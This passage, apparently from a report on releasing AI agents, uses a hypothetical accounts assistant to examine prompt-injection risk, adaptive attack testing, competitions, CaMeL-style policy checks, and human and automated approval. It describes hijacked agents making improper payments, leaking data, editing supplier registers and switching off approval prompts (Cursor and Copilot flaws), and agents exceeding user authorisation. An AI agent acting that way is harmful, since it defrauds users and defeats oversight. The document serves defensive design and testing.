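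Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) explains that each agent runs under its own account in a contained workspace, with access to a few of the user's folders. Agents that integrate with Windows must carry a trusted signature, so Microsoft can revoke and block one that misbehaves. A hostile document could still affect everything in the Documents folder, which on many computers holds the valuable files.

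Microsoft promised more controls before a broad release and has since added some. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) introduced Execution Containers, which limit what an agent can access and do. PCtipp's *Windows für hybride Intelligenz* reports that these are now generally available, while Copilot's ability to carry out tasks using what is on the PC is still to come. Microsoft is therefore releasing the containers before it gives most users the agent. Supporters of the first position would also choose this order.

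### What still blocks the first stage

The three companies mostly present such controls as features of their products. But a staged release only limits harm if the company can detect an attack, stop it and repair the damage. Four conditions should therefore block even a small pilot:

| Blocking condition | What goes wrong | How to check before release |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can switch the feature off quickly | An attack keeps working after the company discovers it | An engineer disables the payment tool in the live system and times how long it takes to stop |
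| The program keeps no record of tool calls | The company can't tell which payments to recall or whom to warn | A tester makes ten calls and finds each one, with its parameters, in a log that the assistant can't edit |
| No named person is responsible for incidents | Alerts wait while teams decide whose problem it is | A tester raises a false alarm on a Saturday and sees who answers |
| A tool can cause serious harm that nobody can undo | A small pilot means fewer victims, but each one suffers the full harm | The team demonstrates how it would reverse each effect, or removes the tool |

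The first three conditions take a few days' work in most companies, and they apply regardless of the attack success rate. One of the main reasons to run a pilot is to learn from it, and a team can't do that without a log.

The condition on irreversible effects is much more demanding. Nobody can unsend an email, so the condition, taken literally, would block almost any assistant that writes to people. It makes sense to limit it to serious harm and to ask whether the program can make an effect reversible. Deleted messages can stay in a recycle bin for 30 days, which would have made the inbox in Anthropic's example recoverable. Outgoing mail can wait in a queue for an hour, and payments can wait until the next working day.

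A data leak can't be undone. If an assistant can search confidential records and write to strangers, this condition requires a safeguard that prevents the leak, and releasing in stages can't replace that safeguard. For such an assistant, the third position is close to the first. Claude in Chrome would struggle to meet this condition, since it can read a user's mail and act on other sites, and the main defences against a leak are trained models. Anthropic warns that a new attack could lead to stolen data.

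### Staging the accounts assistant

The company could release the assistant in three stages, with illustrative figures:

| Stage | What the assistant may do | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts only, for two clerks | Prepare payments and replies, which a clerk checks and sends by hand | 500 real invoices and 300 planted hostile emails with no draft payment to a wrong account |
| Capped payments | Pay suppliers whom the company has paid before, up to £500 a day in total, after a one-day hold | Three months with no improper payment, and a successful test of the off switch |
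| Wider use | Pay any registered supplier up to £5,000 a day, and send replies from fixed templates | Finance staff review the limits every quarter |

In the first stage, `pay_invoice` saves a draft instead of sending an order to the bank. The drafts record every payment the assistant would have made, so the company can compare them with what the clerks paid. Even at this stage, the account numbers in the drafts should come from the supplier register, because a busy clerk might copy a criminal's number from a draft without checking it.

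The one-day hold in the second stage gives someone time to cancel a payment before it leaves. If the clerk misses an error, the company is more likely to recover the money because it could only go to a supplier the company already knows. One improper payment, or one planted email that gets through, should send the assistant back to drafts until the team has found and fixed the cause. The assistant should also return to drafts when the company switches to a new model, at least until the company has repeated the planted attacks.

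At every stage, the record search stays out of any run that reads suppliers' emails, because nobody could reverse a leak.

### Who carries the early risk

Critics object that early users take on a risk they can't judge. Anthropic was unusually open about its 11.2%, but users can't tell from that number how many attacks they will face or how much harm one would do. The company's own experts produced the November figure, and it was still a poor predictor of how stronger attacks would fare, so a volunteer could hardly have judged the risk better.

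Consent answers part of the objection. Adults may try risky products if the maker explains the danger in terms they can use, such as "a hostile email could make this assistant send your files to a stranger". But the person who consents isn't always the one exposed. When an administrator turns on the agent setting in Windows, it applies to everyone who uses that computer. An inbox also contains emails from people who never agreed to join the pilot.

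Limits protect those people better than consent does, because a tool can't leak a record it can't reach, regardless of who consented. They also make the risk easier to describe. A finance director can decide whether to risk £500 a day, even though she can't evaluate an attack success rate of 0.3%.

Compensation would move the cost to the company that chose the launch date. Card issuers commonly refund customers after a theft, which gives them a reason to invest in fraud detection. Anthropic's safety guidance instead makes users responsible for everything Claude does in the browser on their behalf, including purchases and messages. A vendor selling the accounts assistant could promise to refund any payment caused by an injection, and could use the daily cap to estimate roughly what that might cost. If the cost seems too high, the vendor has a good reason to keep the assistant limited to drafts.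 A refund doesn't make up for a leak of a supplier's bank details, so those still need a safeguard from the first day.

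## What can attack testing prove?

A staged release limits losses, but it doesn't settle whether a good test result could justify going live with the model as the only safeguard. By the 3/*n* rule, 300 runs without a successful attack put the attack success rate below about 1%, as long as real attacks resemble the tested ones. Since 2025, several research teams have examined that condition using adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defence.

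### Defences that had passed fixed tests

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. The defences reworded the prompt, trained the model, screened text with a detector, or ran a hidden check for signs of hijacking. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

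The researchers ran a fixed and an adaptive test of several of these defences on the same 80 scenarios from AgentDojo. The fixed test used one standard attack text. In the adaptive test, a search program generated an attack text and revised it based on the target's responses, with up to 800 attempts per scenario.

| Model and defence | Scenarios broken by the fixed attack | Scenarios broken by adaptive search | Median attempts to first success |
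|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no defence | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with PIGuard, a detector | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with MELON, a hidden check | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| GPT-5 Mini, no defence | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection | 5% | 96% | 37 |

None of the attacks in the fixed test succeeded against GPT-5 Mini even without a defence, so any detector added to it would have appeared to work perfectly.

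Part of the gap between the columns exists because the fixed attack got one try per scenario, while the search got hundreds. The search also received more feedback than most outside attackers would, including the detectors' confidence scores. Still, half of the successful searches against PIGuard needed no more than 46 attempts, few enough for a determined attacker to send by email.

The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attacked, the program succeeded in 69%, and at least one person succeeded in every one. A company that relied on the program alone would have wrongly judged nearly a third of those scenarios safe.

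*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave its attacker far less help, showing it only whether an attempt worked and allowing six rounds of revision per target. The paper tested ten defences on five models. With GPT-4o mini, a small older model, the attack success rate rose from zero on the fixed test to 28.0% against PIGuard, and from 12.6% to 33.4% against another filter, DataFilter.

The wording of the user's request also mattered. PIGuard let through 17.3% of attacks when the user spelled out the whole task, and 54.2% when the user let the content determine the task, as in "do everything on my to-do list". A clerk who types "deal with the day's invoices" leaves much of the task to the emails. If testers type complete instructions instead, they will test an easier case than the clerk's requests create.

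Ma and colleagues found that defences that restrict the agent's actions generally resisted attacks better than those that filter text. Nasr and colleagues left out designs such as CaMeL, which fix the sequence of tool calls before reading untrusted text, because the researchers' attack was certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. That supports the argument from design, but it also means the study didn't test those designs.

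### Results from public competitions

Public competitions attract more attackers than a laboratory can hire. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a month-long competition in spring 2025 in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts (about 3.4%) succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly on every type of harmful behaviour tested. Measured by user session instead of by attempt, indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct attacks 5.7%.

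The organisers then built a fixed test from 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran it on 19 models. One attempt per scenario broke 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model, and ten attempts broke nearly all of them for most models. A fixed test can therefore be severe if its attacks are fresh and have already worked on something similar.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition focused on indirect injection, in which 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. Of these attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Success was harder to achieve than in most tests because an attack usually had to cause the harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

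Participants could see the preceding conversation and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause, advantages that a real attacker would often lack. The organisers therefore treat their rates as an upper bound on what a single attack text can do rather than a forecast of real attacks.

When the organisers replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on other models, the results depended heavily on which model each attack had originally beaten. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. A company that tests a strong model with attacks written for a weak one may well see no successes, but that would be little evidence that the model is secure.

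### A stronger attacker in 2026

By autumn 2026, these contests were also nearly too easy for the best models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) note that fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from the indirect-injection competition succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They then built a harder test.

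It has 100 scenarios, and in each one the attacker tries to cause a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's request. For example, an assistant booking a tutor ends up recording someone's blood pressure. The attacker is a group of 16 agents that share notes and make up to 320 attempts per scenario. The table gives the share of scenarios in which each model resisted every attempt.

| Model under attack | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacks, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, up to 320 attempts |
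|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 8% | 1% | 1% |

These numbers probably overstate the danger to a finished product. The researchers switched off Google's safeguards for its Gemini models, and a model that obeys a harmless order, such as recording a blood pressure, may still refuse a malicious one, such as emptying a bank account. In a separate AgentDojo trial with malicious goals and Google's safeguards on, a version of the same attacker broke 6 of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash. This version had only 25 attempts at each scenario and used a weaker model than Argon. A public attack tool broke 2 of the same 80.

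### What happens to the confidence limit

The row for Gemini 4 Argon shows how the 3/*n* rule can mislead. Gemini 3.6 Flash made up to 15,000 attempts on Argon, 150 in each of 100 scenarios, and none succeeded. If those attempts were independent, the upper limit on the success rate would be 0.02% per attempt. Counting scenarios instead of attempts is more careful, and would put the upper limit at 3% of such scenarios. The stronger attacker broke 13% of the scenarios with the same number of attempts, and 34% with its full budget.

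The arithmetic was sound in both cases, but a confidence limit accounts only for chance variation in drawing attacks from a given source. It doesn't bound the success rate of attacks from a different source. Let *p*(*a*) be the chance that attack *a* succeeds. A test with attacks drawn from a collection *D* estimates the average of *p*(*a*) over *D*, while an attacker looks for the attack with the highest *p*(*a*), in *D* or outside it.

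The average success rate can be far below the success rate of the best attack. Suppose one wording in a thousand makes the accounts assistant pay every time, and the rest never work. The average success rate is 0.1%, and a test with 300 randomly chosen wordings has a 74% chance of finding nothing. An attacker who finds the right wording can use it on every company that runs the same assistant. The 2026 competition showed the same contrast on a larger scale. Only 0.5% of attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded, but those successes covered 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main results.

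The competition's attempts weren't independent either, since people tend to reuse their own ideas. Participants averaged about 585 attempts each. If attempts by the same participant had a correlation of only 0.1, the 271,588 attempts would provide about as much information as 4,600 independent ones, and the margin of error would be nearly eight times as wide.

Dependence between attempts can be worse for the defender when attackers learn. Kurakin and colleagues compared an Argon attacker that started each scenario afresh with one that kept a record of what had worked in earlier scenarios. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 35% of scenarios against the first attacker and 5% against the second. Extrapolating from single attempts would have missed this drop, because the later attempts were better than the earlier ones.

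A team can also spoil a test by using it during development. If developers adjust a detector until it catches all 300 test emails, its score on those emails doesn't measure how well it catches new attacks. They need a second set of attacks they have never seen, ideally from people who have studied the detector and are paid to beat it.

### Microsoft's view of penetration testing

Long before language models, software companies faced a similar problem with penetration testing, in which experts attack a nearly finished product to find a way in. Lipner and Howard concluded that "penetration testing is not the way to achieve security". Microsoft used it in the final review of major releases to help judge whether the software was ready, but relied on threat modelling, code review, automated tools and fuzzing to prevent or remove flaws. Lipner and Howard report the security team's opinion, based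 on experience, that threat modelling was the most valuable of these.

If penetration testers found many bugs, the team was supposed to revisit its earlier work, as with any pattern of flaws in the final review. Suppose testers send 40 emails that each get the accounts assistant to make a payment. Training a detector on those emails would fix only what the testers found.

An automated search for injections is closer to fuzzing, which Microsoft valued highly, in its scale and its use of software, and supporters of attack testing could make that point in reply. But developers still can't repair a model's weakness the way they repair a parser bug.

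### The defenders' reply

Resistance to attack is still useful. A model that fails only after 300 attempts by 16 cooperating agents is harder to exploit than one that fails on the first email. Most criminals won't go to that trouble for a small payment, and they may not be able to practise. An outsider attacking a company's in-house assistant gets little feedback and risks alerting someone with every failed email. This protection is much weaker for a product on general sale, because an attacker can buy a copy and practise in private.

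Attackers can also reuse the work of finding an attack. In the 2026 competition, one participant submitted 63 nearly identical successful attacks, which together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The first may have been hard to find, but the others needed only small changes.

There is good evidence that newer models resist attacks better within some model families. Against the strongest attacker at full budget, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in 66% of scenarios and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 1%. In the replay of competition attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

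Greater general ability doesn't guarantee that a model will resist attacks. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 do well on ordinary benchmarks but resisted in only 1% of scenarios. *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models in 41,824 runs and found that greater capability doesn't by itself make a model robust. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between capability and robustness, which chance could explain. A company therefore can't skip the test just because its model is new.

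Tests are most clearly useful for catching regressions. If 500 old attacks all failed last month and 20 of them work today, something has got worse, even if the true success rate of a clever attacker is unknown. Keeping the test fixed makes results comparable over time. A clean replay shows only that the application is no worse than before against these attacks.

### What each result permits

A failed test is the most informative result. If a planted email makes the assistant pay a stranger, that single result proves the attack path exists, with no need for a confidence limit. The company should block the release and look for the cause in the design before it adds another filter.

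A missing test permits no claim about how the application resists attack, so it should block release too, even for a well-designed application.

A passed test shows only that these attackers, with this budget and this knowledge of the defence, did not cause this effect in this version. That can be enough where the worst outcome is a misleading summary that the clerk can check against the original email. The result can also support releasing a system that already has a policy check, by showing how often the check will be needed. It isn't enough when the model is the only barrier between a stranger and the company's bank account, because the company can't choose who attacks it, and evidence since 2025 indicates that a better attacker often defeats a defence that passed earlier tests.

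Within its assumptions, a formal proof can cover attacks that nobody has thought of. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) considers agents that fix their plan before they read any untrusted input. It proves that if the program withdraws every tool an injection could call, no later than the first untrusted read, and never restores any of them, the injection can't leak anything that the plan itself wouldn't reveal. Dongol checked the proof with Isabelle/HOL, software that verifies mathematical arguments. The timing matters because a program that withdraws the tools just after the first untrusted read may already have leaked data from its memory.

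The result holds whatever text the attacker writes, which no test can establish. But it assumes that each injection triggers a single call and that the attacker can't learn anything from the timing of messages. It covers leaks but not harmful actions such as a fraudulent payment, and it excludes agents whose model chooses every tool call, such as the accounts assistant. A program that refuses every call would satisfy the definition, so Dongol says someone must check separately that the agent still does its job. Testers also have to confirm that the real program meets the proof's assumptions.

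Better evidence could still change the conclusion about passed tests. Researchers could keep copies of models that passed, attack them again a year later with the strongest attackers then available, and see which results held. Early signs are poor, since Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 73% of scenarios when it attacked itself and in 34% when Argon attacked it. If several generations of models kept passing, and if applications guarded only by such models lost no more money in use than those with policy checks, it would be hard to justify blocking a release on design alone. Researchers should also test complete applications that have policy checks with adaptive attackers, and count both the improper payments that get through and the proper ones that the checks refuse.

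## Do policy checks and human approvals work, and at what cost?

If passing an attack test can't replace a safeguard between a stranger's email and the company's bank account, the safeguard has to work and leave the assistant worth using. Either a rule in the program or a person's approval satisfies the design conditions, but the evidence for rules is considerably stronger.

### Fixing the plan before reading the email

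CaMeL (2025), the defence from Google and ETH Zurich, builds on Willison's idea of dividing the work between two models. As Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe it, a planning model sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, but never the content of an email or web page. A quarantined model reads that content but has no tools. Suppose the clerk asks the accounts assistant to pay today's invoice from a supplier called Harrow Paper:

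1. The planning model turns her request into a short Python program that finds the email, extracts the account number, amount and invoice number, and calls `pay_invoice` once.
2. An interpreter runs the program and fetches the email. It keeps the text in a variable that the planning model never reads.
3. The quarantined model extracts the three values. Hostile text can make it return wrong ones, but it can't call a tool.
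4. The interpreter records that the values came from the email. Anything the program computes from them carries the same label.
5. Before the payment call runs, the interpreter checks the values and their labels against the company's policy. If an account number from an email doesn't match the register, the interpreter refuses the call.

The first three steps provide control-flow integrity, which means that only trusted input determines which tool calls the program can make. An email with instructions to delete messages can't cause a deletion, because the program has no step that deletes. The email can still affect which of the planned steps run. If the program pays overdue invoices immediately and queues the rest, a supplier can get paid sooner by describing its invoice as overdue.

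The last two steps deal with false data. Without a policy at step 5, CaMeL would send the single payment the clerk asked for to the criminal's account.

### What the protection costs

AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated workplaces, contains 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals across office work, banking, Slack messaging and travel. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted it for teams of agents by dividing each workplace's tools among two to four specialised agents and adding a coordinating agent that assigns the work. They ran 949 attacked tasks on each model, first without CaMeL, then with CaMeL in every agent, and finally with an extended version called multi-CaMeL.

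| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These were fixed attacks, which can make a defence look stronger than it is, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without an added defence. The few attacks that got past CaMeL are more informative than the results where none succeeded, because they all worked the same way. The coordinating agent had copied text from an untrusted source into its instructions for another agent, whose planning model then treated that text as its user's request.

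The accounts assistant would have this flaw if one agent summarised a supplier's email and the coordinator pasted the summary into an instruction to the agent that sends mail. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, any such system loses control-flow integrity if one of its tools returns untrusted text. Multi-CaMeL fixes this by giving each agent two inputs, one for trusted instructions and one for data, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. A company that builds its assistant from several secure agents must therefore still check how the agents pass messages to each other.

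On 112 professional tasks from another benchmark, AssetOpsBench, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the strongest two. If the 13-point drop carried over to an accounts department that handles 40 invoices a day, a clerk would have to process about five more of them by hand.

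Some of this loss comes from fixing the plan early. The planning model must write code to handle a tool's output before seeing it, so developers must first document the format of everything their tools return. A request such as "do whatever this email asks" is harder still, because the steps are in an email the planning model hasn't read. Peters-Gill and colleagues also ran CaMeL without any policies, so their results cover only the fixed plan. A register check would stop more attacks but also refuse some legitimate payments, such as one to a supplier that has just changed banks.

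Filters that look for hostile text can interfere even more with ordinary tasks. Ma and colleagues tested the detector PIGuard with DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a recent model that resisted more than 90% of the fixed attacks without it. PIGuard stopped the rest, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. Newly generated attacks still succeeded 8.2% of the time overall and 13.2% in the banking tasks.

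Checking each call as it happens may reduce task completion less than fixing the whole plan in advance. PACE, Li and colleagues' system, compares the effects of each call with what the user's request authorises. On eight benchmarks, it had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14. Its task completion rate was at most three percentage points below that of an unprotected agent. In a study of its components on 1,167 cases, most of the security came from checking effects.

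However, Li and colleagues measured this low cost on a configuration without the full formal guarantee. The guaranteed version keeps every block that its data-flow analysis requires and rechecks the final call. The tested version can restore a blocked call if the user's request authorises it, and it can repair a call without rechecking it. In a small adaptive test, none of their 30 attacks succeeded, but by the same arithmetic as before, the true success rate could still be almost 10%.

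### When the email forges the record

Forged data can still mislead an agent that separates instructions from data. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes agent data injection, in which hostile text imitates information the agent has reason to trust, such as a message sender's name. Against recent agent defences, planted instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, but forged data succeeded up to 50% of the time.

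An email that the accounts assistant reads might contain text that the model mistakes for a second email, in which the finance director confirms a supplier's new bank account. A rule that relies on the model to identify who sent the confirmation would fail, but the same rule would work if the program took the sender from the mail server's record and the account number from the register. A reviewer therefore needs to know where the rule's facts come from, as well as what it forbids.

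### What a list of payees guarantees

A formal definition can help a team find the gaps in a rule. Dongol (2026), in *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, extends the earlier proofs about leaks to harmful actions. The idea is to compare the real agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and the same checks, but whose model reads untrusted text only as data and never obeys it. The real agent has relative integrity if an attacker can't make it do anything that the reference agent couldn't also do:

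for every run *r* that an attacker can influence, there is a reference run *r*′ with TE(*r*′) = TE(*r*)

TE(*r*) lists the trusted inputs and effects of run *r* in order. The trusted inputs include the clerk's request, and the effects include payments, messages and deletions. The reference agent must start from the same data and receive the same trusted inputs, but it may read a different email. The definition excludes misbehaviour that the trusted inputs alone determine, because such misbehaviour is an ordinary bug.

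In Dongol's example, someone asks an agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. If text in the invoice makes the agent pay Mallory £1,000 as well, the agent fails, because the reference agent would make only one payment. If the text makes the agent pay Mallory *instead of* Bob, the agent passes, because the reference agent would also pay Mallory if the invoice named her as the payee. Relative integrity therefore rules out actions that nobody asked for, but not payment to a wrong account stated in the invoice, so an agent that has it can still need a supplier register to check payees against.

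In one of AgentDojo's banking tasks, a bill contains text telling the agent to pay the attacker too. Dongol proves that a list of allowed payees stops any such payment to an account that isn't on the list, but the list doesn't stop a second payment to a company that is on it.

Suppose Harrow Paper has delivered £200 of paper, and text in its email gets the accounts assistant to call `pay_invoice` twice. Harrow might have planted the text, or a stranger might have done it to cause trouble. The assistant has a daily cap of £500.

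| Rule | First payment of £200 | Second payment of £200 |
|---|---|---|
| The account is in the supplier register | Passes | Passes |
| The day's payments total no more than £500 | Passes at £200 | Passes at £400 |
| Payments for a delivery total no more than its value | Passes at £200 | Refused, because £400 is more than £200 |

The third rule catches the repeat. For an order *o* and a new payment of amount *x*, the program should enforce:

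allow only if paid(*o*) + pending(*o*) + *x* ≤ received(*o*)

Here, paid(*o*) is what the company has paid for the order, pending(*o*) is what the program has approved but the bank hasn't yet sent, and received(*o*) is the value of the goods that have arrived. The earlier limit on `amount` works only if the program counts pending payments. Otherwise, two calls made a second apart could both pass, because the ledger would still show nothing paid. The program also has to check the total and reserve the money in a single step, so that simultaneous calls can't both use the same £200.

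CaMeL would block the injected second call because the program it generated contains only one call. But if Harrow sent two differently numbered invoices for the same delivery and the clerk asked for all invoices to be paid, the program would pay both, as would the reference agent. The order limit blocks the second payment because it depends on what the company received, not on what the supplier writes.

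Allowing one payment per request would be a poor substitute, because a hijacked model could pay the wrong bill and leave the right supplier unpaid. Withdrawing `pay_invoice` once the assistant has read an email is stricter, but it would also block the payment the clerk wanted. Dongol found the same problem in the banking task and concluded that targeted rules block far less legitimate work.

A rule may also prevent leaks without preventing harmful actions, or the reverse. An agent that may fetch only one fixed web address can't send data out in the address, but hostile text can still make it fetch that page when nobody asked. A quarantined model with no tools can include a user's private notes in an answer that the program was going to send anyway, so the notes reach the attacker without the assistant taking any extra action. A team therefore needs to test each rule against both leaks and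 harmful actions.

Dongol's proofs concern simplified models and assume that the plan and the checks are themselves correct. In shipped products, the checks sometimes aren't.

### Cursor's list of approved commands

In the earlier example from the coding tool Cursor, an approved command ran an attacker's code. NVD's *CVE-2026-22708 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, reports that before version 2.3, Cursor ran some commands built into the command line even though they weren't on its list of approved commands and the user hadn't approved them. An attacker whose text reached the agent could use these commands to change settings that the approved command then used.

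In *The Agent Security Paradox*, Lisichkin (2026) reported for the security firm Pillar that the attack worked even if the list was empty. GitHub rated the flaw High. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded no known exploitation in January 2026 but rated the technical impact as total (MITRE, *CVE-2026-22708*, 2026).

Cursor would have passed a release review that checked only for an approval list. A tester who emptied the list and tried every kind of command would have had a good chance of finding the flaw, since no command should have run.

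The accounts assistant could fail in the same way. Suppose its developers add a tool that updates suppliers' contact details and can also change their bank account numbers. A hostile email gets the model to replace Harrow's account number in the register and then pay Harrow's invoice. The register check finds a match and approves the payment to the criminal. The check's code is correct, but it relies on a register that the assistant can change.

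Dongol analyses a related flaw in GitHub Copilot, CVE-2025-53773. Copilot's agent needed approval to run commands but not to edit files in the user's project, and one of those files held a setting that turned off the approval prompts. Hostile text could therefore get the agent to change that setting and then run a command without approval. Since version 1.104, the editor has asked the user before the agent changes such settings.

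The release gate should therefore include attempts to defeat each rule by someone acting as a fully hijacked model:

| What the tester tries | On the accounts assistant | Case that shows the need |
|---|---|---|
| Acting with nothing on the approved list | Empty a copy of the supplier register and call every tool. No payment should leave. | Cursor |
| Changing the facts that the rule relies on | Use the assistant's own login to edit a supplier's account, an order or the spending cap | Cursor |
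| Combining permitted calls into a forbidden result | Pay for one delivery twice, or in ten instalments that add up to too much | AgentDojo's banking task |
| Switching the rule off | Use each tool to try to change the settings that control approvals | GitHub Copilot |

The same test should include legitimate but unusual payments, such as one for a partial delivery or one to a supplier that has changed banks. If the rules block too many of these, staff will ask for an exception, and if anyone can use it, that is as bad as not having the rule.

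### How often people say yes

A person can judge things that no rule covers, such as whether a supplier's explanation for a second invoice makes sense, so Meta's Rule of Two and several of the other design conditions allow human approval as a safeguard. Evidence from coding agents suggests that most approval prompts are not reliable safeguards.

Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts. The figure was 97% by August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

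In an experiment for Anthropic, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% among testers who had seen 50 or more prompts. If two reviewers each caught 13.6% of such commands and their mistakes were independent, together they would catch only about a quarter.

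People probably do somewhat better at work than these numbers suggest. The testers knew they were being evaluated, and they weren't working on their own code, so a mistake would have had no consequences for them. Anthropic also had an interest in the comparison, because it published the result to explain why it was replacing most of these prompts with an automatic reviewer. But even if real users caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve nearly half of them.

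Reviewers of finished code show a similar drift. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of changes proposed by coding agents. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. The agents' changes hadn't become smaller, and approval of changes written by people fell in the same projects. The rise in approvals and the drop in comments together suggest less scrutiny, though they don't prove that more faults got through.

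Many users turn off the prompts. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions with its coding agent started in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports about agents and users' files, found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt hadn't given the user enough information to decide. For example, a prompt may show a routine-looking command that runs a script, but not what the script will do.

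Users rejected 39% of the plans that Anthropic's agent presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People often reject a plan because they want something different, not because it is dangerous, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of care. Still, users evidently read plans, which are less frequent and describe the whole task in terms they understand.

### How an attacker can use an approval

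Even when a reviewer is attentive, the agent can take a different action from the one they approved. In Dongol's example, a user named Alice approves a reply to an email, but her approval lets the agent make its next call to the sending tool with any content. A hijacked model can use that approval to send out her private data, and her reply then never goes out. If she instead approves the exact recipient and text, the program refuses the injected message unless it is identical to her reply.

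Approving a command's exact text isn't quite enough either, as the Cursor case showed, because a familiar command can do something new after an attacker changes its settings. The tool behind the call can also change. In *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, Kim and Kang (2026) found two versions of a GitHub tool that accept the same request to create a code repository. If the request doesn't mention privacy, the newer version makes the repository private and the older one makes it public. If a company rolled back to the older version while a request waited for approval, it would publish code the user had agreed to keep private.

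In a separate test with an artificial tool, Kim and Kang changed the tool's default recipient while calls waited for approval. All 12 calls went to the new recipient. They propose tying each approval to the version of the tool that the user saw, and allowing a replacement only if a reviewer has confirmed that that call will have the same effect.

If the model writes the summary that the clerk reads before approving a payment, an attacker can also influence that summary by putting hostile text in an invoice. The clerk may then read "routine payment to Harrow Paper" when the payment is to someone else.

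### Can another model do the approving?

Automatic review avoids the fatigue. In the same experiment, Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its block rate didn't fall as sessions grew longer. Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations. Hostile text in a file therefore can't reach the classifier directly, which partly answers the earlier objection that a reviewing model reads what the attacker wrote.

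The classifier still makes mistakes. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user authorised, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

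OpenAI published a similar measure for its Codex coding agent. On internal work in March 2026, its automatic reviewer approved 99.1% of requests to act outside the agent's sandbox. Including actions that stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review, 99.93% of all actions went ahead. These figures are good evidence that an automatic reviewer can operate without disrupting ordinary work, but they don't show whether it stops attacks.

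A reviewing model is clearly better than a clerk who clicks through 50 prompts. But even a 10% miss rate is far too high for a tool that can empty an account, so the model should only advise.

### What would make an approval count

For the accounts assistant, an approval could clear a blocker if the clerk saw the facts needed to spot a bad payment and saw few enough requests to read them. The program, not the model, should fill in the screen:

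| What the clerk sees | Where the program gets it |
|---|---|
| The supplier's name and account, with any recent change marked | The supplier register and its change history |
| The amount, next to what the company has ordered, received and already paid | The order database and the ledger |
| The rule that stopped the payment from going ahead automatically | The policy check |
| The source of any value that failed a rule, such as "account number from this email" | The program's record of where each value came from |
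| The time after which nobody can cancel the payment | The payment queue |

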